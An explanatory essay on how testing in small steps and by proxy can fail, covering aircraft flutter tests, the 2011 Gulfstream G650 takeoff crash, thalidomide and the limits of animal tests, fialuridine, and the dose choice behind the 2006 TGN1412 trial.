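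Pilots do not usually have to fly through this extra 15 percent. The FAA expects manufacturers to cover it mainly by analysis, with wind-tunnel and ground tests where needed, and to use flight tests as a final check. In one common method, engineers calculate the effect of the air alone. Below the design dive speed, the air must not add energy to any significant vibration. Between that speed and the 15 percent limit, it may add only as much as the structure's own damping, assumed to be 0.03, can absorb. The guidance sets no minimum damping for flight tests, so the test team has to decide when the measured damping is too low to continue.

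### Gradual and abrupt loss of damping

Suppose testers measure the following damping on two hypothetical aircraft:

| Airspeed (knots) | Aircraft A | Aircraft B |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 320 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 340 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 360 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 380 | 0.06 | −0.06 |

Up to 360 knots, both aircraft lose 0.01 of damping for every 20 knots of added speed. If that continues, their damping will reach zero after another 7 × 20 = 140 knots, at 500 knots. Dividing by 1.15 gives a maximum design dive speed of about 435 knots. For aircraft A, this is a reasonable estimate, and the testers can correct it as they take more readings.

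The same estimate is disastrous for aircraft B, whose damping passes zero at about 370 knots. Its design dive speed should have been no more than about 320 knots, and the crew was already flying 40 knots faster than that at the last normal reading. At 380 knots, a vibration of three cycles per second would double every 1.2 seconds and grow a hundredfold in about 8 seconds. Smaller steps would help only if some of the drop in damping showed up at a speed where the aircraft was still stable. Kehoe warns that a change of only a few knots can make a stable aircraft unstable. The rules partly address this by forbidding any "large and rapid reduction in stability" near the design dive speed, but the manufacturer still has to predict where such a drop might occur.

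Some real aircraft have behaved like A. When the US Air Force tested a KC-135 with winglets (upturned wingtips), two vibrations at 2.6 and 3.0 cycles per second began to interact as the speed rose. Their damping fell gradually, and the testers stopped before it reached zero. An F-16 carrying missiles, bombs and fuel tanks allowed a direct check on the extrapolation, because its oscillations in this configuration grow only to a limited size and a pilot could safely fly to zero damping. A straight line through the earlier readings had closely predicted the speed at which damping reached zero.

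The F-16 result is good evidence for extrapolating a gradual decline in damping, but it is little evidence about an abrupt one. Kehoe doubts that testers could predict a sudden drop between two test points soon enough to avoid flutter. He considers the acceleration from one point to the next the most critical part of the test. During that acceleration, engineers have no new damping figures, so they watch the raw vibration traces and rely on experience.

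### The G650's takeoff tests

In 2011, test crews were measuring how much runway the Gulfstream G650, a twin-engine business jet, needed if one engine failed during takeoff. Gulfstream had guaranteed a takeoff distance of 6,000 feet. To meet that guarantee, the aircraft had to climb through 35 feet at a low target speed, so the pilots had to raise the nose promptly.

A wing produces more lift as it meets the air at a steeper angle, called the angle of attack. Beyond a certain angle the airflow breaks away and the wing stalls. Near the ground, a wing stalls at a smaller angle than it does higher up. Gulfstream knew this but underestimated the difference:

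| | Angle of attack |
|---|---|
| Predicted stall away from the ground | 14.7° |
| Predicted stall near the ground | 13.1° |
| Setting of the stall warning | 12.3° |
| Actual stall in the accident | 11.2° |

Gulfstream's first estimate of the reduction near the ground was 2°, based on wind-tunnel tests and earlier aircraft. The engineer leading the takeoff tests cut it to 1.6°, apparently because he misinterpreted data from earlier flights. The true reduction was about twice as large. In March 2011 the company raised the warning threshold from 11.6° to 12.3° because the warning kept going off and spoiling tests. Even the old threshold would have been slightly too high to warn the crew in the accident.

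### Two rolls and a wrong explanation

On 16 November 2010, a Gulfstream G650 rolled 8° to the right just after the pilot lifted it off the ground. The other pilot pushed the nose down and the crew recovered. The test team decided that the pilot had raised the nose too far, and repeated the test immediately. At a briefing later that month, the pilot presented data showing a maximum angle of attack of 11.5° during the roll. Gulfstream expected the wing to stall at 12.2° at the time, and nobody at the briefing considered whether it had stalled early.

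On 14 March 2011 the aircraft again rolled 8° to the right. While still in the cockpit, the pilots blamed a stall. The lead engineer, who was also worried about a stall, later checked the data with one of them. The angle of attack had reached only 11.5°, and they believed the wing could not stall below 13°. They concluded that a sideways disturbance had caused the roll, and that it was worse because the yaw damper, a system that steadies the aircraft's nose, was switched off.

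Their first explanation was right, but they rejected it because it contradicted the predicted stall angle. The roll was evidence that the prediction was wrong, and the NTSB found that the flight data already collected were enough to work out the true angle. Gulfstream had analysed similar rolls on two earlier aircraft more closely, but one of those had scraped a wingtip and the other had landed hard. The company's chief test pilot suggested that the FAA's involvement in those tests might also explain the closer attention.

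Another warning was that the aircraft consistently exceeded its target speed at 35 feet. The team tried to correct this by changing how the pilots raised the nose, but the target itself was wrong. Gulfstream had set it using a method from an earlier aircraft and had not checked it in a simulation. After the accident, the company raised the target for these conditions from 135 to 150 knots.

### The twelfth takeoff

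On 2 April 2011 at Roswell, New Mexico, the crew made 11 takeoffs, and in every one the speed at 35 feet was 4 to 12 knots above the target. They had been raising the nose to 9°, pausing, then raising it further, and they began to shorten the pause. The lead engineer had told them to abandon a takeoff if the nose reached 11° early on, but the instructions did not specify when this limit stopped applying. On the tenth takeoff the nose reached 11° about half a second after liftoff. An engineer on the ground remarked that it was a little high, and the tests continued. The angle of attack had peaked at 10.3°, which was probably only about 1° below a stall, although the team would have thought the margin was nearly 3°.

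On the twelfth takeoff the pilot did not pause at 9°. The outer part of the right wing stalled as the aircraft left the ground, and the stall warning came 1.7 seconds later. The pilot lowered the nose until the warning stopped, but the warning was set too high, so it stopped while the wing was still stalled. The wingtip struck the runway, and the aircraft slid off the runway, hit a concrete structure and burned. The two pilots and two flight test engineers died.

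### What small steps need

The G650's test programme had an advantage over the Ju 90's because there were warning signs and its instruments recorded them. More sensors would probably not have helped, because the team already had the measurement it needed and misread it. In flutter testing, however, the instruments can be inadequate, and an abrupt loss of damping may give no useful warning.

A test crew also needs enough height and time to back off. A pilot who sees damping fall at high altitude can slow down to a speed already shown to be safe. The G650's pilots had neither height nor time on takeoff. The ground has little effect on the wing above about 100 feet, so they could not have practised the same stall at a height that left much room to recover. Small steps are a poor way to find such a limit unless engineers have first estimated it well by other means. Gulfstream later used computer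 simulations of the airflow to recalculate the stall angle, and had pilots practise the revised takeoff in a simulator before flying it.

Someone must also have the authority to stop the tests and a reason to use it. Gulfstream had no adequate process to ensure that senior engineers reviewed unexpected results before high-risk tests continued. The NTSB also found that an aggressive schedule and weak technical oversight had made staff reluctant to raise problems that might slow the programme. Gulfstream suspended the takeoff tests until the end of 2011. It then ran computer simulations at the test site and compared them with each takeoff as it happened. If the aircraft behaved abnormally or accelerated more slowly than predicted, testing would stop until the engineers could explain why. A roll like the one in March would have halted the tests under this rule, even if everyone present thought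 it was harmless.

Even a well-run programme can lose an aircraft, so it should put as few people on board as possible. Flutter engineers sometimes flew with the pilot to read the instruments, until radio links let them work from the ground. Gulfstream had five people following its tests from a trailer at Roswell but still carried two engineers on the aircraft. The people on the ground could perhaps have done some of those engineers' work. NASA has also reduced the risk to the aircraft in flutter research. Its engineers attached a small test wing beneath an F-15B, according to NASA Tech Briefs, so they could study flutter in flight without making the aircraft's own wings flutter.

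## Thalidomide and the limits of animal tests

Flight testers can test the aircraft itself, but drug developers have to start with proxies, usually rats or mice. Thalidomide is the best-known case in which this went wrong. Critics of animal research say the tests failed to predict what the drug did to unborn children, while defenders reply that nobody had given it to a pregnant animal.

### What the company tested

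The German firm Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in 1957 as a sedative, and pregnant women also took it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that companies sold it in 46 countries and that over 10,000 children were born with severe defects. Many had arms so short that their hands grew close to the shoulder, a condition called phocomelia.

*The History of Thalidomide*, a chapter that openly defends animal experiments, describes Grünenthal's early tests as superficial. Mice survived single doses of more than 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while a rival sedative killed half the mice at 600 milligrams per kilogram. Mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits also seemed to tolerate smaller daily doses for 30 days. Grünenthal marketed the drug as completely harmless.

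The researchers who first tested thalidomide never measured how much of it reached the animals' blood. The drug barely dissolves in water, so the mice may have absorbed very little. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at Distillers, the British distributor, raised this possibility when he published his own tests. He later gave mice finely ground thalidomide in sugar solution and found it highly toxic, so the original tests had understated the drug's toxicity even in mice.

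The chapter states categorically that no pregnant animal received thalidomide before people did. A lawyer for Australian victims drew the same conclusion from company documents, according to Medical Xpress (2012). *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4* (Donovan, An and colleagues, 2018) says in passing that the drug won approval in Europe partly because tests in pregnant rodents had produced no limb defects, but it cites no such test. According to Vargesson, exactly what Grünenthal did is still debated. The evidence seems to favour the chapter's account.

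Grünenthal has said that it met the standards of the time. But in 1954 the developer of another sedative, meprobamate, fed it to rats for months, mated them in the twelfth week and examined their young. Grünenthal could certainly have done the same, though one example doesn't show that such tests were normal.

### How doctors found the harm

The first warning was nerve damage. In October 1959 a German neurologist asked Grünenthal whether thalidomide could have harmed three of his patients, and the company replied that it knew of no such effects, although doctors and pharmacists had been reporting similar symptoms since April. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases. Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing the drug for the FDA, had read about the nerve damage and was also worried about the drug's use during pregnancy. She withheld approval, so thalidomide never went on general sale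 in the United States.

The birth defects took longer to explain. One clinic in Krefeld had seen four limb deformities in all of the 1950s, then saw 13 in ten months. In August 1961 a paediatrician named Weicker had the histories of 20 affected children, and thalidomide appeared in five of them. He dismissed the connection because someone had told him, wrongly, that Americans used the drug widely and had no such cases. When he checked again in November, he found 34 cases in which the mother had taken it.

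In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride delivered three babies with similar malformations in five weeks, at a hospital where he had never seen one before. Thalidomide was the only drug all three mothers had taken. McBride persuaded the hospital to stop using it in June 1961, then tried to test it on the hospital's mice and guinea pigs. He had too few animals and little expertise, and he approached a professor of pharmacology who did not think his evidence justified the cost of a study. In Germany, Widukind Lenz reached the same conclusion as McBride and wrote to Grünenthal on 16 November. The drug left the German and British markets that month.

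Some experts still had doubts, because many women who took thalidomide had healthy babies. The drug harms the embryo only between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation, so a woman who took it only after that period could have a healthy baby. The doubts ended when the number of affected births fell sharply after the drug was withdrawn.

### Rabbits, rats and mice

Somers began testing pregnant animals as soon as he heard of the reports. In April 1962 he announced that rabbits given thalidomide had borne young with shortened front legs. His dose of 150 milligrams per kilogram was much higher than a patient's, but it produced peak blood levels only about three times as high as a patient's. He later got the same effect with 30 milligrams per kilogram. Researchers later found malformations in several other small mammals and in eight species of monkey.

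Mice and rats mostly did not develop the limb defects. Mice showed none even at 4,000 milligrams per kilogram, whereas 0.5 milligrams per kilogram can harm a human embryo, according to *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy*. Rat embryos more often died, and the mother's body reabsorbed them. About 20 papers in the two years after the drug's withdrawal reported smaller litters and signs of lost embryos.

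Some of the negative results were probably mistakes. Rats and mice often eat deformed young, so a tester who waits for a natural birth may never see them. Thalidomide also breaks down quickly in water unless it is acidic enough, and some researchers may have injected only its inactive breakdown products. Other results came from very few animals. The studies that found pigs and bushbabies (small African primates) resistant each used four animals.

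Defenders of animal testing are therefore right that Grünenthal omitted the relevant test. In *Here's What Thalidomide Taught Us About the Importance of Thorough Drug Testing*, the Foundation for Biomedical Research, which supports animal research, goes further and says that testing pregnant animals could have prevented the tragedy. Tests on pregnant rabbits could have done so, but a company in 1957 would quite likely have used rats or mice. It could easily have seen a few small litters, found no deformed young, and sold the drug with more confidence.

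Regulators have tried to correct both faults. The United States, the European Economic Community and Britain tightened their drug laws in the 1960s, according to the Society of Toxicology. *Beyond Body Weight* explains that international guidelines now call for reproductive tests in two species, typically one rodent and one non-rodent. This rule would probably have revealed thalidomide's danger, though a different drug could still harm human fetuses without harming those of either test species.

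### Cereblon and SALL4

Researchers took almost 60 years to find a good explanation for why thalidomide doesn't cause the same birth defects in mice as in humans. Cells dispose of unwanted proteins by tagging them for destruction, and a protein called cereblon helps determine which ones are tagged. Thalidomide attaches to cereblon and changes its surface, so cereblon binds to proteins it normally wouldn't.

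Donovan and colleagues looked for the proteins that disappear as a result. They treated human embryonic stem cells with thalidomide and two closely related drugs, then measured about 10,000 proteins. Only one, SALL4, fell substantially with all three drugs. SALL4 switches on genes that an embryo needs to build its limbs. People who inherit one faulty copy of the SALL4 gene can have deformities so similar to those caused by thalidomide that doctors have mistaken them for thalidomide victims. A second group independently identified SALL4 in the same year and saw it disappear in rabbit fetuses, according to *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide*.

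Proteins are chains of amino acids, and very small differences in two of these chains seem to protect mice:

- **Cereblon.** At position 388, humans, rabbits and the sensitive monkeys have the amino acid valine. Mice and rats have isoleucine, which is slightly bulkier and gets in the way when cereblon tries to grip a new protein.
- **SALL4.** The part of mouse SALL4 that cereblon would grip differs from the human version at five places.

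Donovan and colleagues tested each difference separately. When they put human cereblon into mouse cells, thalidomide destroyed several other proteins but left mouse SALL4 intact. Mouse SALL4 also survived in human cells, until the researchers changed those five amino acids to the human ones. This explains an earlier puzzle described in *Unlocking a dark past* (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018). Other researchers had given mice a human-like cereblon, but the mice still had no limb defects, because their SALL4 was still the mouse version.

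The SALL4 explanation is convincing but may be incomplete. In *Thalidomide-induced limb abnormalities in a humanized CYP3A mouse model*, thalidomide deformed the limbs of cultured mouse embryos that carried human genes for breaking down drugs. If these embryos still had mouse cereblon and mouse SALL4, drug metabolism must matter too. *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy* notes that nobody has conclusively shown SALL4 to be responsible for all the damage, and names two other proteins that may contribute.

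A toxicologist in 1957 could not have known any of this. Mice resemble humans in many ways that make them useful for testing, and nothing about a mouse's size, anatomy or pregnancy would have suggested that a few amino acids could make it resistant to thalidomide.

### Fialuridine

The developers of fialuridine, an experimental drug for chronic hepatitis B, ran the standard animal tests. The tests, in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys, gave no sign that the drug would severely damage the human liver.

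In 1993 doctors at the US National Institutes of Health gave fialuridine to 15 patients in a trial that was meant to last 24 weeks. McKenzie and colleagues described the outcome in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1995. In week 13, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The doctors ended the trial and told all the patients to stop taking the drug, but some kept getting worse. In all, seven had severe liver damage, of whom five died and two survived after liver transplants. Patients in earlier trials had taken fialuridine for only two to four weeks, which was too short to reveal the danger.

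The delay comes from fialuridine's effect on mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy. The drug resembles one of the building blocks of DNA, so mitochondria build it into their own DNA. A liver cell can run on its existing mitochondria for weeks before it fails, and by then stopping the drug may be too late.

In 2006, Lee and colleagues offered an explanation for the species difference. In human cells, a transporter protein called ENT1 sits in the membrane of the mitochondria and lets fialuridine in. The mouse version lacks a short sequence that would direct it there, so far less of the drug gets in. As with SALL4, the species difference seems to come from a few amino acids.

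Tests on some animals would have revealed the danger. After the deaths, researchers gave fialuridine to woodchucks for 12 weeks, and the animals also developed fatal liver damage. Woodchucks are rodents, so a required rodent test could have detected or missed the toxicity, depending on which rodent the developers picked.

### What the statistics count

Two famous failures do not show how often animal tests fail. Several groups have tried to measure this, but their figures answer different questions.

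Olson and colleagues (2000) examined how often a drug's harmful effects in people had also appeared in animals. Twelve drug companies supplied data on 150 compounds that had caused 221 such effects. Of these, 43 percent had appeared in rodents, 63 percent in non-rodents, and 71 percent in at least one of the two groups. If the two groups missed effects independently, the combined figure would have been about 79 percent (1 − 0.57 × 0.37). It was lower because rodents and non-rodents tend to miss the same effects, so adding a second species helps less than it would if their misses were independent.

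The 71 percent measures sensitivity, the share of real dangers that a test detects. Every compound on the list had harmed someone, so the study could not show how often animals react badly to drugs that are safe for people. It also left out compounds that nobody gave to people because they looked too toxic in animals, and some of these would presumably have counted as successes for the animal tests.

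Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, examined how far 281 treatments had progressed at least ten years after they were first tested in animals. Half had reached a human study, 40 percent a randomised trial and 5 percent regulatory approval.

The paper also reports 86 percent "concordance" between animal and human results. For each treatment, Ineichen and colleagues divided the share of human studies with positive results by the share of animal studies with positive results, and the ratio averaged 0.86. If 80 percent of the animal studies of a drug were positive and 69 percent of the human ones were, the ratio would be about 0.86. The figure is therefore not the percentage of treatments that worked in animals and also worked in people. Animal and human results often agreed, but Ineichen and colleagues suspect that this is partly because animal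 studies and early human trials share weaknesses, such as a lack of randomisation. Only half of the randomised trials were positive, compared with 79 percent of the animal studies.

*Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) collected 121 publications and found reported success rates from 0 to 100 percent. Some publications counted drugs and others counted symptoms or experiments, and they defined success differently. Much of the evidence was old or at high risk of bias, so an average of these rates would mean very little.

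Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, reviewed 1,257 small-animal studies, mostly in rats, of treatments for sudden injuries such as burns and spinal damage. The studies were published between 1990 and 2010, and 251 of them (20 percent) tested a treatment that went on to human trials. The reviewers traced 83 drugs from those 251 studies and counted only 3 as clear successes, meaning new drugs that regulators approved for the injury tested in the animals.

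Of the other 80, trials showed definitively that 15 did not work. Regulators approved 29 for a different condition, 4 for the same injury with some qualification, and 5 only in certain countries. The remaining 27 were still experimental or were things like food supplements. The 83 include only drugs that reached a trial, so the success rate for all drugs tested in animals would be lower than 3 in 83.

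Entwistle and colleagues also argue that rodents fail to predict safety, because six of the seven drugs approved for the same injury later raised major safety concerns. One, a growth hormone, more than doubled the death rate among critically ill adults in a trial. But the animal studies in the review tested whether treatments helped injured animals, not whether they were toxic, so they are weak evidence about how well toxicity tests work. The studies were also often poorly run, with clearly adequate randomisation in only 18 percent, so better experiments on the same rats might have predicted more.

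### Failed drugs and false reassurance

Critics often point out that most drugs that do well in animals fail in human trials. The philosopher Jane Johnson puts the figure at 95 percent in *Lost in Translation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, though she counts animal testing as only one of the causes. Many drugs fail because they do nothing for the disease, and companies drop others because they would not sell, so this figure is not the rate at which animal tests wrongly suggest that a drug is safe. When a drug doesn't work, the animal studies that suggested it would were wrong, but the toxicity tests may have been correct.

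An example makes the difference clearer. Leenaars and colleagues recalculated an older comparison of drug effects in rats, dogs and people, and got a sensitivity of 76 percent and a specificity of 72 percent. (Specificity is the share of harmless cases that a test correctly passes.) Suppose these rates apply to 1,000 new compounds, of which 200 are dangerous to people:

| | Animals show harm | Animals show no harm | Total |
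|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous to people | 152 | 48 | 200 |
| Safe for people | 224 | 576 | 800 |
| Total | 376 | 624 | 1,000 |

Developers take the 624 drugs that pass the animal tests into human trials. If 95 percent of them fail there, 593 drugs fail, but at most 48 of these were unsafe in humans despite passing the animal tests. The other 545 or more were safe, as the animal tests had suggested, and failed for some other reason.

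The best argument for animal tests is that they work as a filter. In the table, they reduce the share of dangerous compounds among those given to volunteers from 20 percent to just under 8 percent. A test can therefore be wrong about a quarter of the time and still spare many people from harm. But the tests also reject 224 safe compounds, some of which might have been good medicines.

Shanks, Greek and Greek (2009), in *Are animal models predictive for humans?*, object that nobody has tested this defence, since companies do not give people the compounds that poisoned animals. The objection is fair, and this gap makes the specificity figure much less certain than the sensitivity figure. But Shanks and colleagues also want a test to be right at least 95 percent of the time before medicine relies on it, which seems too strict for a filter that comes before careful human trials.

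Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, caused liver failure in fewer than 1 percent of the people who took it. An ordinary animal test would probably miss such a rare effect even if animals reacted exactly like people. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an effect that occurs in one animal in 1,000, a company would have to dose about 3,000 animals.

### Replacing animal tests

In 2022 the US Congress stopped requiring drugs to be tested in animals before human trials. Companies may now use other methods, but animal tests are still allowed. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out many animal tests, beginning with those for monoclonal antibodies (proteins designed to bind to one target in the body). The agency wants animal studies to become the exception in safety testing within three to five years. In December 2025 it proposed shortening or dropping six-month monkey tests for some antibodies.

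The British government published its own strategy in November 2025. It aims to end animal tests for skin and eye irritation by the end of 2026, and to cut some studies on dogs and monkeys by 2030.

Antibody drugs often bind much better to the human version of their target than to an animal's, so an animal may hardly react to them. Monkeys tolerated TGN1412, an antibody that made six volunteers critically ill in 2006.

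The FDA supports its plan partly by noting that more than 90 percent of drugs that seem safe and effective in animals never win approval. As the example above shows, we can learn little about safety tests from this figure. It also doesn't show that the replacements, which include computer models and small pieces of lab-grown human tissue, would do better.

The liver chip provides more direct evidence. It is a device about the size of a memory stick in which human liver cells grow alongside flowing liquid. Ewart and colleagues (2022) tested 27 drugs on 870 of these chips. The chips detected 87 percent of the drugs known to damage the liver and gave no false alarms for the harmless ones. However, the sample of drugs was small, and many of the researchers worked for Emulate, which makes the chip.

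The choice of drugs also favoured the chip. Many of the toxic ones had reached patients because animals had tolerated them, so animal tests were bound to do badly on this list. A fair comparison would include drugs that animal tests had correctly ruled out, but researchers can't easily confirm that those drugs would harm people, because people never took them.

A liver chip would not have detected thalidomide's effect on embryos, though human stem cells might have. In Donovan and colleagues' experiment, the protein SALL4 disappeared within hours, and they recognised the danger because geneticists had already linked faulty SALL4 to deformed limbs. Without that knowledge, a toxicologist who saw one protein out of 10,000 disappear would have had no particular reason to stop the drug.

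## The TGN1412 trial and the choice of a first human dose

The German company TeGenero developed TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat rheumatoid arthritis and a type of leukaemia. Unlike Grünenthal, which probably never gave thalidomide to a pregnant animal, TeGenero tried to test its drug on the right species. It chose monkeys whose version of the drug's target looked the same as the human one. In March 2006, it gave six healthy men one five-hundredth of the dose the monkeys had tolerated, and all six became critically ill.

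### A drug that activates T cells

T cells are white blood cells that help direct the immune system's attacks, and most of them carry a receptor called CD28. A T cell normally becomes active only if it recognises its particular target and receives a signal through CD28. TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 alone, even if they had not recognised their targets.

Activating T cells could harm patients whose immune systems already attack their own bodies, but TeGenero expected the drug to act mainly on regulatory T cells, which restrain the others. Similar antibodies had helped rodents with autoimmune disease. The immunologist Peter Lachmann wrote in the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) that he found this selectivity surprising, because nearly all T cells of the main helper type carry CD28. The antibody's developers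 had proposed that all the T cells respond at first and release a signalling protein, which then stimulates the regulatory T cells so strongly that they suppress the rest. Lachmann thought this explanation should have prompted some caution, since the balance between the two groups of cells could easily differ between species.

The balance does seem to work in rats. After the London trial, Müller, van den Brandt and colleagues gave rats a similar antibody and saw two waves of activation. Most of the early changes faded within 48 hours, then the regulatory T cells became active again. The rats did not react as the volunteers had.

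### 13 March 2006

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes the trial, which took place in a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six men received the antibody and two received saline. Staff began the infusions at 8 a.m. and started a new one every ten minutes. The first headaches came 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, so the staff had almost no chance to see a reaction in the first volunteer before they dosed the last.

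The antibody had set off a cytokine storm. Cytokines are proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other, and a sudden excess of them causes inflammation throughout the body. The median level of one cytokine, TNF-alpha, rose from about 3 picograms per millilitre to 1,760 within an hour and 4,676 within four. The men developed fevers of about 40°C and their blood pressure fell. Later their lungs and kidneys began to fail.

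All six were in intensive care within 16 hours. Doctors gave them steroids and dialysis, and put two on ventilators. They all survived after 4 to 21 days in intensive care, but one man lost his toes and some of his fingers, according to the NZ Herald.

The British medicines regulator found nothing wrong with how the drug was made or given. It blamed an "unpredicted biological action", as Day (2006) reported in *Agency criticises drug trial*. But TeGenero had raised the possibility of a cytokine storm in its own brochure for investigators, because an earlier antibody that activates T cells had caused such storms. The company thought the risk was low. A draft of the information sheet for volunteers mentioned cytokine release, but the final version did not.

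### How TeGenero chose the dose

The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) describes the usual method for choosing a first human dose. Developers find the highest dose that doesn't harm animals, convert it to a human equivalent, and divide the result by a safety factor of at least 10.

Jennifer Sims of AstraZeneca went through TeGenero's dose calculation in a presentation for European regulators, *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*. The macaques had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight, the highest dose they received. Converting by body surface area instead of weight gives a human equivalent of 16 mg/kg, because a small animal has more surface area for its weight. A safety factor of 10 would have allowed a first dose of 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero used a factor of 160 and chose 0.1 mg/kg.

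A safety factor allows for people being more sensitive to a drug than the test animals. If macaques fall ill at 100 milligrams per kilogram, for example, people might fall ill at 10. But TGN1412 didn't cause a cytokine storm in macaques at any dose they received, so testing them at 50 milligrams per kilogram didn't show what dose would cause one in humans. Nobody could therefore tell whether dividing that dose by 160 made it low enough.

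### Nine-tenths of the receptors

TeGenero could have estimated how many of the volunteers' CD28 receptors the antibody would occupy. The share depends on the antibody's concentration in the blood, c, and on its binding constant, K, which is the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors:

occupancy = c / (c + K)

For a 70-kilogram man, a dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram is 7 milligrams. He has about 2.5 litres of plasma, the liquid part of blood, so the concentration just after the infusion is 2.8 milligrams per litre. A mole of the antibody weighs about 150,000 grams, so that concentration equals 18.7 nanomoles per litre. K is 1.88 nanomoles per litre, which makes the occupancy 18.7/(18.7 + 1.88), or about 91 percent.

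The formula assumes that binding uses up very little of the antibody. Sims's figures of 1.9 million T cells per millilitre and 150,000 receptors per cell give a receptor concentration of about 0.47 nanomoles per litre. The antibody therefore outnumbers the receptors by about 40 to 1, and correcting for the bound antibody barely changes the answer. (Sims's own receptor concentration is twice as high, but the occupancy still comes to about 90 percent.)

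The same formula shows why the large safety factor did so little:

| Dose (mg per kg) | Where the dose comes from | Receptors occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Human equivalent of the macaque dose | 99.9% |
| 1.6 | Safety factor of 10 | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | Dose in the London trial | 91% |
| 0.01 | For comparison | 50% |
| 0.001 | Dose that Sims recommends | 9% |

TeGenero cut the dose by a factor of 160, but this lowered receptor occupancy by only about 9 percentage points. At the higher doses, most of the antibody had no receptor to bind to, so removing it made little difference. Lowering occupancy to even 50 percent would have required cutting the dose by a factor of about 1,600.

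The same occupancy can have different effects depending on what the drug does to the receptor. Sims thinks 90 percent may be a reasonable starting point for a drug that blocks a receptor, but suggests less than 10 percent for one that activates CD28. The calculated occupancy may also be somewhat too high. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* reports later laboratory measurements of about 45 to 80 percent, which are still far above Sims's limit.

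A cruder calculation also suggests that the dose was too high. In an experiment published in 2003, human T cells began to multiply at 0.1 micrograms per millilitre of the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived. Reaching that concentration in 2.5 litres of plasma takes 0.25 milligrams of antibody, or less than 0.004 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The London dose was about 28 times higher. Nobody knew whether the two antibodies were equally potent, but such a large gap should have worried TeGenero.

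### Why the macaques stayed well

TeGenero had a reasonable argument for using macaques. Researchers later sequenced the CD28 gene in 25 monkeys and found that the part of the receptor outside the cell was identical to the human one (*Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies*). TGN1412 also bound about equally well to T cells from both species. But the monkeys' T cells did not show the rise in calcium that accompanies activation.

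*Monoclonal antibody TGN1412 trial failure explained by species differences in CD28 expression* (Eastwood, Findlay et al., 2010) gives the best explanation of why the macaque tests did not predict the cytokine storm. Effector memory T cells have already responded to an infection and can release cytokines quickly when they meet it again. In humans, the helper cells of this type carry CD28, but in macaques they lose it as they mature. In macaques, the antibody therefore could not bind to the cells that would have caused the storm. TeGenero had checked that the receptor was the same in both species, but not that the same cells carried it.

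Ordinary laboratory rodents would not have helped. TGN1412 binds poorly to their version of CD28, and rodents in very clean cages get too few infections to develop effector memory T cells, according to *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model*.

The macaques did show a faint warning sign. Two cytokines, IL-5 and IL-6, rose about 9-fold at 5 milligrams per kilogram and 18-fold at 50. TeGenero's investigators did not think this very important, because the animals looked healthy and had no increase in TNF-alpha or interferon-gamma, another inflammatory cytokine. In the volunteers, TNF-alpha and interferon-gamma were the first cytokines to rise sharply.

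Some researchers doubt that T cells alone explain the reaction. Sandilands, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *Were monocytes responsible for initiating the cytokine storm in the TGN1412 clinical trial tragedy?*, suggest that monocytes, another kind of white blood cell, may have started it. The T-cell explanation seems stronger because it accounts for what happened in the macaques as well as in the volunteers, but other cells may have made the reaction worse.

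### Reproducing the storm in human cells

The obvious tests on human blood, which could have avoided the species problem, also failed to reveal the danger. After the trial, scientists at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control added TGN1412 to blood samples. The samples did not release large amounts of cytokines and the white cells did not multiply, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007).

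The institute's scientists then fixed the antibody to a surface. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* (Stebbings, Findlay and colleagues, 2007) reports that human white blood cells now released large amounts of cytokines and multiplied rapidly. The paper also concludes that the volunteers had received close to the dose that stimulates T cells most.

The likely reason is that a fixed antibody can hold many CD28 receptors close together, which strengthens the signal. In the body, neighbouring cells can probably have the same effect by binding the antibody's stem, the Fc region. In a tube of diluted blood, few such cells press against each T cell. A 2024 review, *Living in LALA land*, argues that researchers have underestimated the role of the Fc region.

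Eastwood and colleagues used antibody fixed to plastic to identify effector memory cells as the main source of the cytokines. Other researchers reproduced the reaction in mice carrying human immune cells. These tests are useful for finding out whether a new antibody can cause a cytokine storm, but less useful for choosing a dose, because antibody packed onto plastic may be much more potent than the same amount in a patient's blood. The scientists also knew from the trial what reaction to look for. In 2005, a company that tested its antibody only in solution could have honestly reported that human cells tolerated it.

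### Starting from the smallest effect

The British government appointed an Expert Scientific Group under Gordon Duff to recommend ways to make first trials in humans safer. Its final report, in December 2006, called for more cautious dosing, more sharing of safety information and better access for regulators to independent experts, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006).

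The main change in choosing doses was to use the minimal anticipated biological effect level, or MABEL, which is the lowest dose that developers expect to have any biological effect in people. They estimate it from receptor occupancy, the concentrations at which human and animal cells respond, and the doses that have an effect in animals. For TGN1412, Sims estimated 0.003 milligrams per kilogram from the T-cell experiment and 0.001 from receptor occupancy. She recommended the lower dose, which was a hundredth of what the volunteers received.

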